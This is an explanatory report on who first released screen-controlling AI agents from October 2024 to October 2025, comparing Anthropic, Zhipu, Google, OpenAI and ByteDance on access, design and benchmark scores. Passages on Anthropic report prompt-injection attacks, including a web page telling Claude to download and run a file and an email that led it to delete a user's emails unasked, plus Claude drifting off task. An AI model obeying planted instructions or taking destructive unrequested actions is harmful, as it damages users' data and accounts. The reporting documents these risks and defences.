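# Who released screen-controlling AI agents first: the launches of October 2024 to October 2025

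## What a screen-controlling agent is, and when each one was launched

A screen-controlling agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI system that carries out a task by reading a screen and issuing clicks, taps, scrolls and keystrokes. It works through the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the buttons, menus and text fields people use to operate software. For example, a user might ask the agent to order groceries or book a restaurant table, and it would navigate the shop's website or the booking page much as a person does.

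Between October 2024 and October 2025, five companies released agents of this kind: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance in China. People disagree about which came first, partly because the companies released different things to different people. For example, Anthropic released an unfinished tool to programmers, while Google let a few chosen testers try a browser extension.

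### How the agents work

All of these systems run much the same loop, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. The software gives the model a screenshot. The model works out the next step in writing, taking account of earlier screenshots and actions, and then outputs a click, a scroll or some typing. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

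The model produces text, which can include an instruction such as a left click at (640, 60), measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. A separate program performs the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, the customer supplies both this program and the computer, which should be a virtual machine or container kept apart from sensitive data.

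Suppose someone asks an agent to book a dog's check-up through a vet's web form, which has a box for the owner's name, a drop-down menu of dates and a Submit button. On the first turn, the model receives the request and a screenshot of the empty form, locates the name box and returns a click at that spot. The next screenshot shows a cursor in the box, so the model returns the owner's name as text to type. On the next turn it clicks the date menu, but the new screenshot shows that the menu has not opened because a cookie notice has covered that part of the page. The model closes the notice and goes back to the menu. A few turns later, only the Submit button remains, and a cautious agent asks the user to confirm before clicking it, since a booking has effects outside the screen.

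Real agents have trouble at these same points. Anthropic warns that its model, Claude, can struggle to operate drop-down menus and scrollbars with the mouse, and suggests keyboard shortcuts instead. It also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

The loop can also end because of an error, a safety stop or a decision by the user, according to Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025). Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds unless the developer changes the limit, so that a malfunctioning agent cannot run up a bill indefinitely. OpenAI trained Operator, its first browser agent, to hand control back to the user for logins, payment details and the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The companies also have to guard against prompt injection, in which text placed in a web page or file causes the agent to follow someone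 else's instructions.

Each turn requires planning, which means deciding what to do next, and grounding, which means finding the exact place on the screen to do it. A model can correctly plan to press Submit and still click forty pixels too low. In *AutoGLM*, the paper on Zhipu's agent, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) attributed most errors on existing tests to grounding. They had a planner describe its target in words, such as the Submit button on the bottom right, and trained a separate model to turn the description into coordinates. On a set of 165 website tasks, the share that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed using screenshots rose from 18.2% to 27.3%. With an older OpenAI model, GPT-4 Vision, it rose from 18.8% to 36.4%. The planner was the same before and after, so the gain came from better grounding. ByteDance instead trained a single model to do both jobs.

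The systems also differ in what they read. ByteDance's model, described in *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025), sees only an image of the screen. Google's Project Mariner, which Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind announced in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, took in the pixels together with the page's text, code and forms. According to *UI-TARS*, machine-readable descriptions of a web page or phone screen, such as page structure and accessibility data, are long-winded, vary from platform to platform and often require special permissions. Yet in 2026 Anthropic added a tool that reads page structure alongside the screenshot because, according to its *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API*, agents then hit web elements more reliably. A strict definition of screen control might admit only agents that work from the image, which could change which launch counts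 as the first.

### How they differ from older automation

Software can often operate other software without using the screen, through an application programming interface (API), a set of structured commands that one program accepts from another. If the vet offered an API for bookings, a program could send the name and date in one message without filling in the form. But many applications have no API, or keep it closed to outsiders. In *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, a survey led by Microsoft researchers, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) see this as a main attraction of working through the screen, because most applications have a GUI and an agent that can use one needs no cooperation from the software's maker.

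Programs that press buttons grew out of software testing, where a tool called jRapture could record and replay a person's actions as early as 2000. They spread into offices as robotic process automation (RPA), which companies use for repetitive paperwork. Someone writes the steps in advance, with a tool such as Selenium for web pages or AutoIt for desktop programs, and specifies how the script should recognise each button, such as by its position, colour or label. When the page changes, a person has to repair the script, as Zhang and colleagues explain. If "screen control" is read loosely enough to include these tools, they came first by more than two decades. With the later agents, the user states a goal instead of writing the steps, and the model works out the steps from whatever is on the screen.

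### The stages of release

A company can release a product in stages, so a launch date is useful only if the reader knows which stage it refers to. The earliest sign may be a press report about something the company has not confirmed. Google's agent was known as Jarvis before Google introduced it as Project Mariner, which explains Engadget's headline *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*. An announcement comes from the company itself and may consist of only a video.

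After that, outsiders can use the agent. The company selects invited testers. Google called its testers "trusted testers", and Zhipu took applications for the Android version of AutoGLM through a form. A developer beta is open to anyone who signs up, but only programmers can do much with it. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta of this kind, and Google's "public preview" of October 2025 was similar. A paid preview gives an early version to some of a company's paying customers, who need no programming skill. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) offered the agent as a "research preview" to subscribers in the United States of ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month according to Willison's launch-day note, also titled *Introducing Operator* (2025).

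General availability means that the company no longer labels the product unfinished. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the end of the beta for computer use on the company's own API to 19 August 2026, almost twenty-two months after the beta began. Open weights are a separate route: the company publishes the model's files, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-72B-SFT* is the download page for the largest version of its model, which also comes in two smaller sizes.

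Parts of one product can be at different release stages. In November 2024, while the Android version of AutoGLM was still restricted to invited testers, Liu and colleagues reported that anyone could use some of AutoGLM's browser functions by installing the Qingyan plug-in from the Chrome or Edge store. The plug-in's release was closer to an ordinary consumer release than to a developer beta.

| Date | Maker and system | What it controlled | Who could use it |
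|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic, computer use with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A whole desktop computer, which the developer supplied | Developers, in public beta, through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI |
| 25 October 2024 | Zhipu, AutoGLM | Web browser; apps on Android phones | Anyone with the browser plug-in, for selected functions; invited testers on Android |
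| 11 December 2024 | Google, Project Mariner | The active tab of the user's Chrome browser | Trusted testers |
| 21 January 2025 | ByteDance, UI-TARS | Desktop, web and phone screens | Anyone able to download and run the model |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI, Operator | A remote browser | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States |
| 7 October 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Mainly web browsers, with some ability on phones | Developers, in public preview, through Google AI Studio and Vertex AI |

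AutoGLM's release date is less certain than the others. At the end of 2025, the AutoGLM team dated the first release to 25 October 2024. Liu and colleagues' project page gives 28 October, and the *AutoGLM* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, gives the same date and links to that page. Both dates are after Anthropic's launch, so the order of the table is the same either way.

The third column depends on whether one describes the model or the product. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) sorts eleven agents by platform and places Operator with the desktop systems, along with Claude and UI-TARS. The model behind Operator could handle a full desktop in tests, but subscribers got an agent that worked in a browser.

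### How developers test them

Comparisons of these agents repeatedly use four benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. *OSWorld* (2024) is the broadest, with 369 tasks on real operating systems that may involve any application or several at once. After each task, a script checks the state of the machine to see whether the agent succeeded. People complete about 72% of the tasks. Scores depend on the step budget, the maximum number of actions the agent may take, so two OSWorld results are comparable only if their budgets match.

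WebArena tests agents only in a browser, on copies of websites that the testers run themselves, including a shop, the back office of an online store and a discussion forum. It has 812 tasks, and people complete about 78% of them. Zhipu's grounding experiment used WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks with answers that researchers checked by hand. WebVoyager uses live websites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. This makes it more realistic in one respect, but OpenAI describes most of its tasks as relatively simple, so high scores on it are weak evidence of an agent's ability.

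AndroidLab tests an agent on a simulated Android phone, using the system's own functions and English-language apps that run offline. This leaves out much of what people do on a phone, so Liu and colleagues also tested AutoGLM on physical phones, with seven popular Chinese apps for tasks such as messaging, shopping and travel, and had people judge the results.

### Who was first: the rival answers

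- Anthropic was first, because in October 2024 it released what it called the "first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta", frontier models being the most capable of their time.
- Zhipu was first to put such an agent in the hands of ordinary users, and the AutoGLM team adds that the industry regarded theirs as the first with true phone use.
- Start-ups and researchers were earlier than any of the five companies: *Training for Computer Use*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, has the start-up Adept promoting the idea in early 2022.
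- Google and OpenAI were level with Anthropic in what they could build, and released later by choice.
- ByteDance was not first, but within three months it had caught up, with a model that anyone could download.

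## The view that Anthropic was first

Anthropic's launch was the earliest of the five. From 22 October 2024, any developer who signed up could have Anthropic's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, operate a computer. Claude could work across a whole desktop, whereas Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator, which followed within about three months, worked only in a browser. Anthropic therefore has the best claim among the five companies if a release means that outsiders can use a system without an invitation, and screen control means operating any program on the computer.

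### What developers received

Anthropic's release notes list the new computer use tools under 22 October 2024. Amazon (2024) gives the same date for the public beta on Bedrock, its service for using other companies' AI models. Engadget's *Anthropic is letting Claude AI control your PC* (2024), published that day, reports that the beta was already open.

According to AWS's *Announcing three new capabilities for the Claude 3.5 model family* (2024), Amazon's cloud customers had to request access to the model on Bedrock, and at first they could use it only through the company's Oregon region. Access was otherwise open, and the AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* entry lists no restrictions on customers.

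In *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, Willison (2024) described setting up a computer for Claude on launch day. He used one command to run Anthropic's demonstration code, which created a Linux desktop inside a container on his Mac. A web page showed a chat panel beside a live view of the desktop. He asked Claude to go to his website and search for pelicans, and it succeeded on the first try. Claude also compiled two small programs, installed video software and ran queries on his blog's database, but it filled a Sudoku grid with invalid numbers.

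Anthropic also let developers give Claude a text editor and a command line, which sends typed instructions straight to the operating system. Claude may have used the command line to install software, so installing software is weaker evidence of screen control than the pelican search.

In the single turn shown in the AWS post, a script sent Claude a screenshot of a Linux desktop with the request "Find me a hotel in Rome." Claude replied that it could see the Firefox browser and returned an instruction to move the mouse to its icon at (35, 65).

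That turn used 3,443 input tokens and 106 output tokens, the small units of text or image data by which AI companies charge. Jackson (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer*, lists Anthropic's prices as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the turn cost about 1.2 cents. A whole task could cost far more, because it takes many turns and the developer's program typically resends the conversation so far with each request. Jackson cites a user who paid about $1.30 to have Claude open and categorise one web address.

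Asana, Canva, Cognition, DoorDash, Replit and The Browser Company had begun trying the feature before the announcement. Anthropic said that some of their tasks took hundreds of steps. Replit was using Claude to check apps while its own coding agent was still building them.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* includes a demonstration of more ordinary office work, in which Claude had to copy suppliers' details from a spreadsheet into a request form. The spreadsheet had no email addresses, so Claude looked up the first supplier in a search portal and then filled in the form. Anthropic chose this example, so it shows what Claude could do when a run went well but gives little evidence of how often that happened.

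### How Anthropic trained Claude to click

According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude looks at a screenshot and counts how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move. Anthropic had to train it to count accurately. Without that training, models have trouble giving mouse commands, much as they often struggle to count the letter A in "banana".

Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety reasons. The company's researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude learned to use other software. Claude also corrected itself and tried again when something blocked it. This matters to the claim that Anthropic was first because it suggests that Claude had a general skill, unlike older automation tools. Anthropic gave no figures for how much training this took.

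Willison considered the ability to give screen coordinates the most important new feature, because earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably locate a point on a screenshot. He added that Google's Gemini could already draw boxes around objects in an image, so Anthropic might only have caught up. Google therefore had a form of grounding before Anthropic's launch, but it had not yet released a product that combined this with the other abilities an agent needs, such as deciding what to click and noticing when a click has failed.

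Anthropic's written instructions to the model indicate what could go wrong. Anthropic told Claude to check a screenshot before moving the cursor, to click the centre of a button rather than its edges, and to take another screenshot if a window had not opened. It also advised developers against sending screenshots larger than about 1280 by 800 pixels, because resizing could cause problems.

The computer tool worked from images of the screen and did not require page structure or accessibility data, so Anthropic's launch counts even under the strict definition of screen control.

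### The launch scores

Anthropic tested Claude on OSWorld and gave it only screenshots. Claude completed 14.9% of the 369 tasks within the standard limit of 15 steps. The next-best system in the screenshot-only category scored 7.8% according to the launch post, or 7.7% according to *Developing a computer use model*. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's score runs from 11.3% to 18.5%, so its lead was probably not due to chance.

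When Claude was allowed up to 50 steps, its score rose to 22.0%. Anthropic attributes this to the extra steps in the launch post, but according to the addendum, it had also improved the prompt for that run, which may explain some of the gain.

| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps and improved prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Office software | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
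| Daily use | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% |
| Professional software | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.5% |
| Several applications together | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.4% |

Claude did worst on office software and on tasks involving several applications, which are common in the repetitive paperwork that Anthropic hoped developers would automate. The extra steps barely helped on the tasks involving several applications. The fall on operating-system tasks may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap widely.

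Anthropic ran these tests itself. It retired this version of Claude from its API on 28 October 2025, so outsiders can no longer repeat the tests there.

At launch, Jackson reported a higher success rate for Claude, 46% in a test of booking flights. That matches Claude's score on the airline part of TAU-bench, in which a model uses APIs to serve simulated customers, so it does not measure screen control.

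Anthropic was open about the feature's weaknesses. Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. The scrolling trouble may have been partly due to the tool's design, which had no scroll command until 24 February 2025. Claude also saw the screen as a series of still images, so it could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two screenshots. While Anthropic was recording launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it abandoned a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

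### What Anthropic's claim to be first leaves out

Anthropic called Claude 3.5 Sonnet the "first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta". Each part of that description rules out some possible predecessors.

The word "frontier" limits Anthropic's claim to exclude start-ups and university groups with less capable models, though Anthropic did not define the cut-off. It also excludes agents that developers built around another organization's model. According to Anthropic's own figures, another system had already completed 7.8% of the OSWorld tasks using screenshots, so Claude was not the first AI system to operate a desktop that way.

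"Offer" excludes systems that a company has built but not released, or has shown only in a video or a research paper. An unreleased agent at Google or OpenAI would not count, however good it was. A general-purpose model that some customers had managed to use for clicking buttons would not count either, if its maker did not provide that as a feature.

"Public beta" excludes invitation-only trials, including the one Anthropic had just run with its six early customers. It also marks the feature as unfinished.

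On these terms the claim holds against the other four companies, though the next launch, Zhipu's AutoGLM, came only three days later. If Zhipu had launched a week earlier, Anthropic would have had to argue that Zhipu's model was not a frontier model, or that a browser plug-in with selected functions was not a public beta, and either argument would be much less certain than a launch date.

Others have repeated the claim more loosely. PPC Land, a marketing news site, wrote that the release made Claude "the first frontier AI model to offer computer use functionality". Here "public beta" describes the release but no longer limits the claim, so a rival's earlier private trial could disprove it.

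### Whether a developer tool counts as a product

The main objection is that Anthropic had not released a product. A sceptic could fairly say that it had released a component for other companies' products, and that the component was not very reliable. Ordinary Claude subscribers could not use the screen-control feature in October 2024 because, as Jackson reported, the Claude apps were getting a version of the new model without it. The AI Agent Index classes the system as a language model without scaffolding, the surrounding software that turns a model into a complete agent. Claude also failed about 85% of the OSWorld tasks at the standard budget.

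The failure rate is a poor reason to disqualify Anthropic's release. Nobody has set a minimum success rate for a release, and any minimum would have to apply to the other companies too. OpenAI called Operator a research preview, and Google gave Project Mariner only to trusted testers.

The missing software is a better objection, but Anthropic did publish demonstration code, which gave Willison a working agent with a chat window after one command. It also expected developers to build the feature into products for the public. In its 2025 documentation, it told them to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent before enabling computer use. Supplying a component to developers counts as releasing it, even if the public can't use it on its own. The objection does show that Anthropic didn't have the first consumer product, but Anthropic never claimed that it did.

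### When Anthropic's own subscribers got screen control

Subscribers waited another ten months, until Anthropic started its browser pilot on 26 August 2025 (Anthropic, *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*). The pilot required the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome*, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026) confirms the date of the later desktop launch, and The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) gives the date of the Windows version.

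| Date | Product | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, as a pilot | 1,000 Max subscribers |
| 16 September 2025 | The same extension | 10,000 Max subscribers |
| 29 September 2025 | The same extension | All Max subscribers still on the waitlist |
| 24 November 2025 | The extension in beta, now called Claude in Chrome | All Max subscribers |
| 18 December 2025 | The same beta | Subscribers to any paid plan |
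| 23 March 2026 | Desktop control in the Claude Cowork and Claude Code products, as a research preview | Pro and Max subscribers |
| 3 April 2026 | Desktop control on Windows | Pro and Max subscribers |
| August 2026 | Claude in Chrome, generally available | Subscribers to any paid plan |

By this measure, Anthropic was late. OpenAI released Operator to paying subscribers seven months before Anthropic's Chrome pilot, and Zhipu's browser plug-in came out even earlier.

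Anthropic had reasons for treating developers and subscribers differently. In 2024 it judged it better to introduce computer use while its models were still fairly weak, so that safety problems would come up before the stakes were high. Some came up at once. Willison's launch-day post links to an attack by Johann Rehberger, who put instructions on a web page for Claude to download and run a file. Developers could limit the damage by running Claude on an isolated machine, as Anthropic advised, but a subscriber's own browser is usually logged in to email and other accounts.

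Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that in 2025, 23.6% of 123 test attacks of this kind succeeded against the extension when its new safeguards were off. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the safeguards on, the success rate fell to 11.2%. Anthropic said this was better than the rate for its existing computer use feature, so developers had been using a more vulnerable system than the extension, which Anthropic limited to 1,000 subscribers.

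The consumer products also relied less on the screen than the 2024 beta did. The desktop feature, described in Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), first looks for a direct connection to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar, and uses the mouse and keyboard only if there is none. It asks for permission before opening a new application. Unlike the 2024 beta, it needs no programming or separate machine. It arrived seventeen months after Anthropic released whole-desktop control to developers.

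## The view that Zhipu was first to put such an agent in ordinary users' hands

Anthropic at first offered screen control only to developers, and its subscribers did not get it until August 2025. Zhipu launched AutoGLM on 25 October 2024, three days after Anthropic's beta, and let anyone with the Chrome or Edge browser try part of it. Users installed the plug-in for Qingyan, Zhipu's chatbot, and asked for what they wanted in ordinary language, without writing code or setting up a virtual machine. The next agent that people could use without technical skill was OpenAI's Operator, which launched ninety days later and required a $200-a-month subscription.

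Zhipu therefore has the best claim among the five companies to have reached ordinary users first, although its plug-in offered only selected functions. AutoGLM could also operate an Android phone, but at launch Zhipu opened that version only to invited testers.

### What people could do with AutoGLM at launch

KOCPC's *No hands needed!* (2024), a news item on a Taiwanese technology site, appeared the day after the launch. It compared AutoGLM with Anthropic's new feature because both imitate how a person uses a device, Claude on a computer and AutoGLM on a phone.

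Users could type or speak their requests. In one of KOCPC's examples, a user asks for an Americano, and AutoGLM opens a delivery app, finds two nearby shops, and asks which one the user prefers and whether they want a plain or flavoured coffee. Testers had also posted their own videos of AutoGLM looking for a good-value hotel near a tourist sight and sending a video from the phone's album to a friend on WeChat. People outside Zhipu were therefore using the phone version almost immediately, but they had to sign up for a closed test, and Zhipu had given no date for a wider release.

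There is less evidence for the browser version. According to a report carried by the stockbroker Futu, users could already try AutoGLM by installing the plug-in but had to apply for the Android version. This matches the access terms in Zhipu's own paper.

Liu and colleagues posted recordings, at normal speed, of AutoGLM working in a browser. In them, it reserved restaurant tables, created an issue on the software site GitLab, and approved every review containing the word "sweet" in the admin pages of an online shop. It also searched Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, for the most popular illustrated guides to Rome and listed the sights they recommended.

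The plug-in offered only selected functions, so its users may not have been able to do all of this. If they couldn't, the launch would count for less. A plug-in that can find and summarise travel guides does operate web pages, but most people would expect an agent to complete a booking too.

### Why some catalogues give 28 October

KOCPC reported on 26 October that Zhipu had announced the agent on 25 October, along with a voice model called GLM-4-Voice. This settles the launch date, because a report from 26 October could not have described a launch on 28 October. The AutoGLM team also gives 25 October as the date.

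The later date, 28 October, is that of the research paper by Liu and colleagues. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, lists the paper under that date. The paper's project page has the words "Initial Release 2024.10.28" above the demonstration videos, so the words probably refer to the release of the paper and its videos. The AI Agent Index took its date for the product from that page.

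*Zhipu Unveils AI Agent Apps as OpenAI CEO Warns of China's Rapid Advances* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025) dates the unveiling of AutoGLM even later, to an event in November 2024, but Zhipu presented an upgrade at that event.

In one of the browser recordings, AutoGLM is asked to reserve a table for 7:30 pm on 23 October 2024. The booking had to be made before then, so Zhipu must have had a working browser agent by that evening. That was too soon after Anthropic's launch for Zhipu to have built the agent in response.

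### How AutoGLM planned, clicked and learned

Claude both decides what to do and works out the coordinates of each click. Zhipu split these jobs between two models. The planner describes its target, such as a form's Submit button, in words, and the grounding model finds it on the screen.

Liu and colleagues call the written description an "intermediate interface". They separated the two jobs because planning has to be flexible, while grounding has to be accurate. There may be several sensible ways to fill in a form, but the Submit button is in only one place. Zhipu could then train the grounding model on pictures of buttons and their positions without also teaching it how to complete a form, and could improve the planner without making the clicks less accurate.

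Zhipu then trained the planner by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to success. *WebRL* (2024) describes the method for browser agents and identifies three obstacles. There are too few training tasks. The agent gets little feedback, because it may take many actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. And because the agent and its tasks keep changing, later training can undo earlier gains.

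WebRL's training runs in a cycle:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks.
2. A second model, which has learned to recognise success, judges the outcome of each attempt.
3. The system uses the failed attempts to write new tasks.
4. Training updates the agent, with adjustments meant to keep its progress steady, and the agent moves on to the new tasks.

For example, if the agent failed at the task of approving every review containing "sweet", the system might next have it find those reviews or approve just one. This gives the agent more practice at what it does badly, without anyone having to write thousands of exercises by hand.

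The method greatly improved small models. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, it raised the success rate of Zhipu's GLM-4-9B from 6.1% to 43%. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly more, from 4.8% to 42.4%. The gain therefore came mainly from the method, and another company could have achieved much the same with its own model.

### What AutoGLM read

The strict definition of screen control covers only agents that work from images, and AutoGLM meets it less clearly than Claude does. In Zhipu's grounding experiment, the planner worked from screenshots. But the two models in *WebRL* cannot process images, so they must have worked from each page's text or code. A browser agent trained this way may use page structure as well as, or instead of, images.

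The 2024 phone version is also an uncertain case. An ordinary Android app can press buttons inside other apps only through the system's accessibility service, which exists mainly for disabled users and can also supply a text description of what is on the screen. An agent installed as an ordinary app can therefore get this description, whether or not its model uses it.

Zhipu's later phone model, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, is a clearer case. According to Z.ai's documentation, it interprets the screen visually and controls the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that lets developers operate a phone from a computer.

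### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested AutoGLM in two settings on the web and two on phones.

| Test | Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAB-WebArena-Lite | 165 tasks on copies of websites | 55.2%, or 59.1% with a second attempt |
| OpenTable | 200 restaurant bookings on the real site | 96.2% |
| AndroidLab | 138 tasks in nine apps on virtual phones | 36.2% |
| Popular Chinese apps | Common tasks in seven apps on physical phones, with people judging the results | 89.7% |

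On VAB-WebArena-Lite, AutoGLM completed about 91 of the 165 tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 30 (18.2%). GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, whereas Zhipu had trained AutoGLM specifically to operate websites. The result therefore shows how much such training helps, but not that Zhipu had a better model overall.

The OpenTable result is much higher because the job is narrower. Every booking involves the same site and the same few choices, such as the restaurant, the date and the number of people. Ordinary users might well prefer an agent that succeeds 96% of the time at one common errand to one that attempts everything and fails often. But the score is weak evidence of how AutoGLM would do on a site it had not practised on.

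Zhipu's agent had its weakest result on AndroidLab, where it completed about 50 of 138 tasks. With so few tasks, chance alone could move the success rate by about eight percentage points either way. The result was still good for its time. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidLab*, trained six openly available models for the same benchmark, which raised the average success rate from 4.59% to 21.50% for text-only models and from 1.93% to 13.28% for models that also process images.

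Seven of AndroidLab's ten authors also worked on AutoGLM, so they knew exactly what the benchmark measured. But they made it public, which lets outsiders inspect the tasks and run other agents on them.

The same agent scored 89.7% on the Chinese apps, probably because the tasks were easier and more familiar. The demonstrations on the project page include ordering a half-sugar Americano on Meituan, leaving a five-star review for a roast duck restaurant, and "liking" the boss's latest WeChat post with an admiring comment. Zhipu wanted people to use AutoGLM for errands like these, so the higher figure may be a fair guide to how well it handled them in those seven apps, but the AndroidLab score is a better guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

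Zhipu ran all these tests itself. Outsiders had no easy way to check the results while AutoGLM was new, because Zhipu did not publish a phone model for download until more than a year later.

### The upgrade and GLM-PC in November 2024

Zhipu presented its upgraded AutoGLM on 29 November 2024. According to Liu Baodan (2024), in *Zhipu delivers the latest results of AI Agent*, it could carry out tasks of more than 50 steps and move between apps. Users could also choose their own short phrase to start a long task.

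At the same event, Zhipu launched GLM-PC, an agent for desktop computers. At launch it could attend meetings in the user's place, process documents, search the web and summarise what it found. GLM-PC was Zhipu's closest match to Anthropic's control of a whole computer, but it came more than five weeks after Anthropic's release, so Zhipu was not first on the desktop.

GLM-PC can reasonably be called a screen-controlling agent. It used the model CogAgent, and Zhipu AI's *CogAgent* (2024) explains that the December 2024 version takes screenshots as input. But Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, admitted at the time that large models were still some distance from replacing people in office work.

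Zhipu returned to the desktop on 10 March 2026 with AutoClaw, which people could install like any other application on Windows or macOS. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches AutoClaw for one-click local AI deployment to rival tech giants* (2026) reports that it was a packaged version of an existing agent, OpenClaw.

### When everyone could use the phone agent

The next version was AutoGLM Rumination, a free agent that could do lengthy web research and act on websites. Reuters' *China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race* dates the launch to 31 March 2025, at an event in Beijing. The AI Agent Index gives 22 March, but Reuters is the better source for the date because it was reporting that day's news.

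*China's Zhipu Unveils World's First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants* (Xu Wei, 2025) reports that AutoGLM 2.0 followed on 20 August 2025. This time people could install it without an invitation. If a user asked for 20 bubble teas from the nearest shop with a discount coupon, AutoGLM would get past the advertisements, choose the drinks, set the quantity and apply the coupon, then stop at the payment page for the user to confirm.

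The AI Agent Index dates this version to 10 September 2025. That cannot be the launch date, because the same entry lists the web and iPhone versions as available since August.

| Date | Release | What it operated | Other dates in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2024 | AutoGLM | Web browser; Android phone | 28 October 2024; November 2024 |
| 29 November 2024 | Upgraded AutoGLM | Web browser; Android phone | |
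| 29 November 2024 | GLM-PC | Desktop computer | |
| 31 March 2025 | AutoGLM Rumination | Websites | 22 March 2025 |
| 20 August 2025 | AutoGLM 2.0 | A phone or computer in the cloud | 10 September 2025 |
| 8 December 2025 | Open-AutoGLM | Android phone connected to a developer's computer | |

AutoGLM 2.0 worked on a virtual phone in the cloud, so users could keep using their own. The AutoGLM team says it also wanted to keep the agent away from people's phones and personal WeChat accounts. Users could replay each action on the virtual phone or step in. For websites, AutoGLM used a cloud computer, which the user could take over to type a password.

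These arrangements limited the damage a mistake could do, but there is little public evidence of how safe the agent was. The AI Agent Index found no safety evaluation by Zhipu and no testing by outsiders.

By then AutoGLM could also operate full desktops. Zhang Xinyue reports that it scored 48.1 on OSWorld and says it was far ahead of its competitors, but she doesn't say how many steps it was allowed, so the score is not directly comparable with Claude's 14.9% or 22.0% from the year before.

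On 8 December 2025 Zhipu published the phone agent for anyone to download, including a model called AutoGLM-Phone-9B. The agent came with demonstrations for more than 50 popular Chinese apps and also worked with English-language apps such as Gmail and Google Maps. Its licences let other companies modify it and build it into their own products. According to TechNode, Zhipu wanted phone makers and other hardware companies to use it to reproduce a working phone assistant on their own systems.

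The team said it made this release because it did not want a few manufacturers to control how AI uses phones, thought people's chats, payments and photos should stay on systems they control, and hoped other developers and researchers would build on its work. Running the agent required some programming, so the release suited developers better than the ordinary users Zhipu had reached with the plug-in.

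### Whether it was the first true phone agent

Zhipu's supporters also make a separate claim about phone use. The AutoGLM team says the industry regarded the October 2024 release as "the world's first AI Agent with true Phone Use capabilities", but does not name anyone who said so at the time.

News outlets have instead called later versions the first. Global Times' *Chinese start-up launches new AI agent amid sector's 'explosive growth'* (2025) described the March 2025 release as a world first. Xu Wei called AutoGLM 2.0 the world's first mobile agent that August, and Gong Qian's *From Mobile Phones to AI Assistants* (2025) did the same in September. If the 2024 version was a true phone agent, these reports are wrong about AutoGLM 2.0. The press seems to have called whichever Zhipu product was newest the first, so these reports add little support to the claim that Zhipu was first.

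The team's own account makes it clearer what "true" might mean. The team describes the 2024 release as the first AutoGLM that could reliably complete a whole sequence of operations on a real device. They say that in November 2024 AutoGLM sent a "red packet", a digital gift of cash, by reading the screen and pressing the buttons one at a time, without a script or an internal API. In this sense, a true phone agent carries out a request from start to finish by using ordinary apps as a person would.

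By that definition, AutoGLM was the first phone agent from any of the five companies. Claude operated a desktop, and Project Mariner and Operator worked in browsers. ByteDance's UI-TARS could operate phones, but it came out on 21 January 2025, almost three months after AutoGLM.

In October 2024, Zhipu had a version of AutoGLM that anyone could use, as a browser plug-in, and a separate version that could operate a phone but was open only to invited users. This ranking counts the invited test as a release. By the same standard, Google released Project Mariner in December 2024, when it gave the agent to trusted testers. If invited tests do not count, Zhipu's browser plug-in still dates from October 2024, but its phone agent no longer comes before UI-TARS, which anyone with suitable hardware had been able to download for seven months when AutoGLM 2.0 opened to the general public in August 2025.

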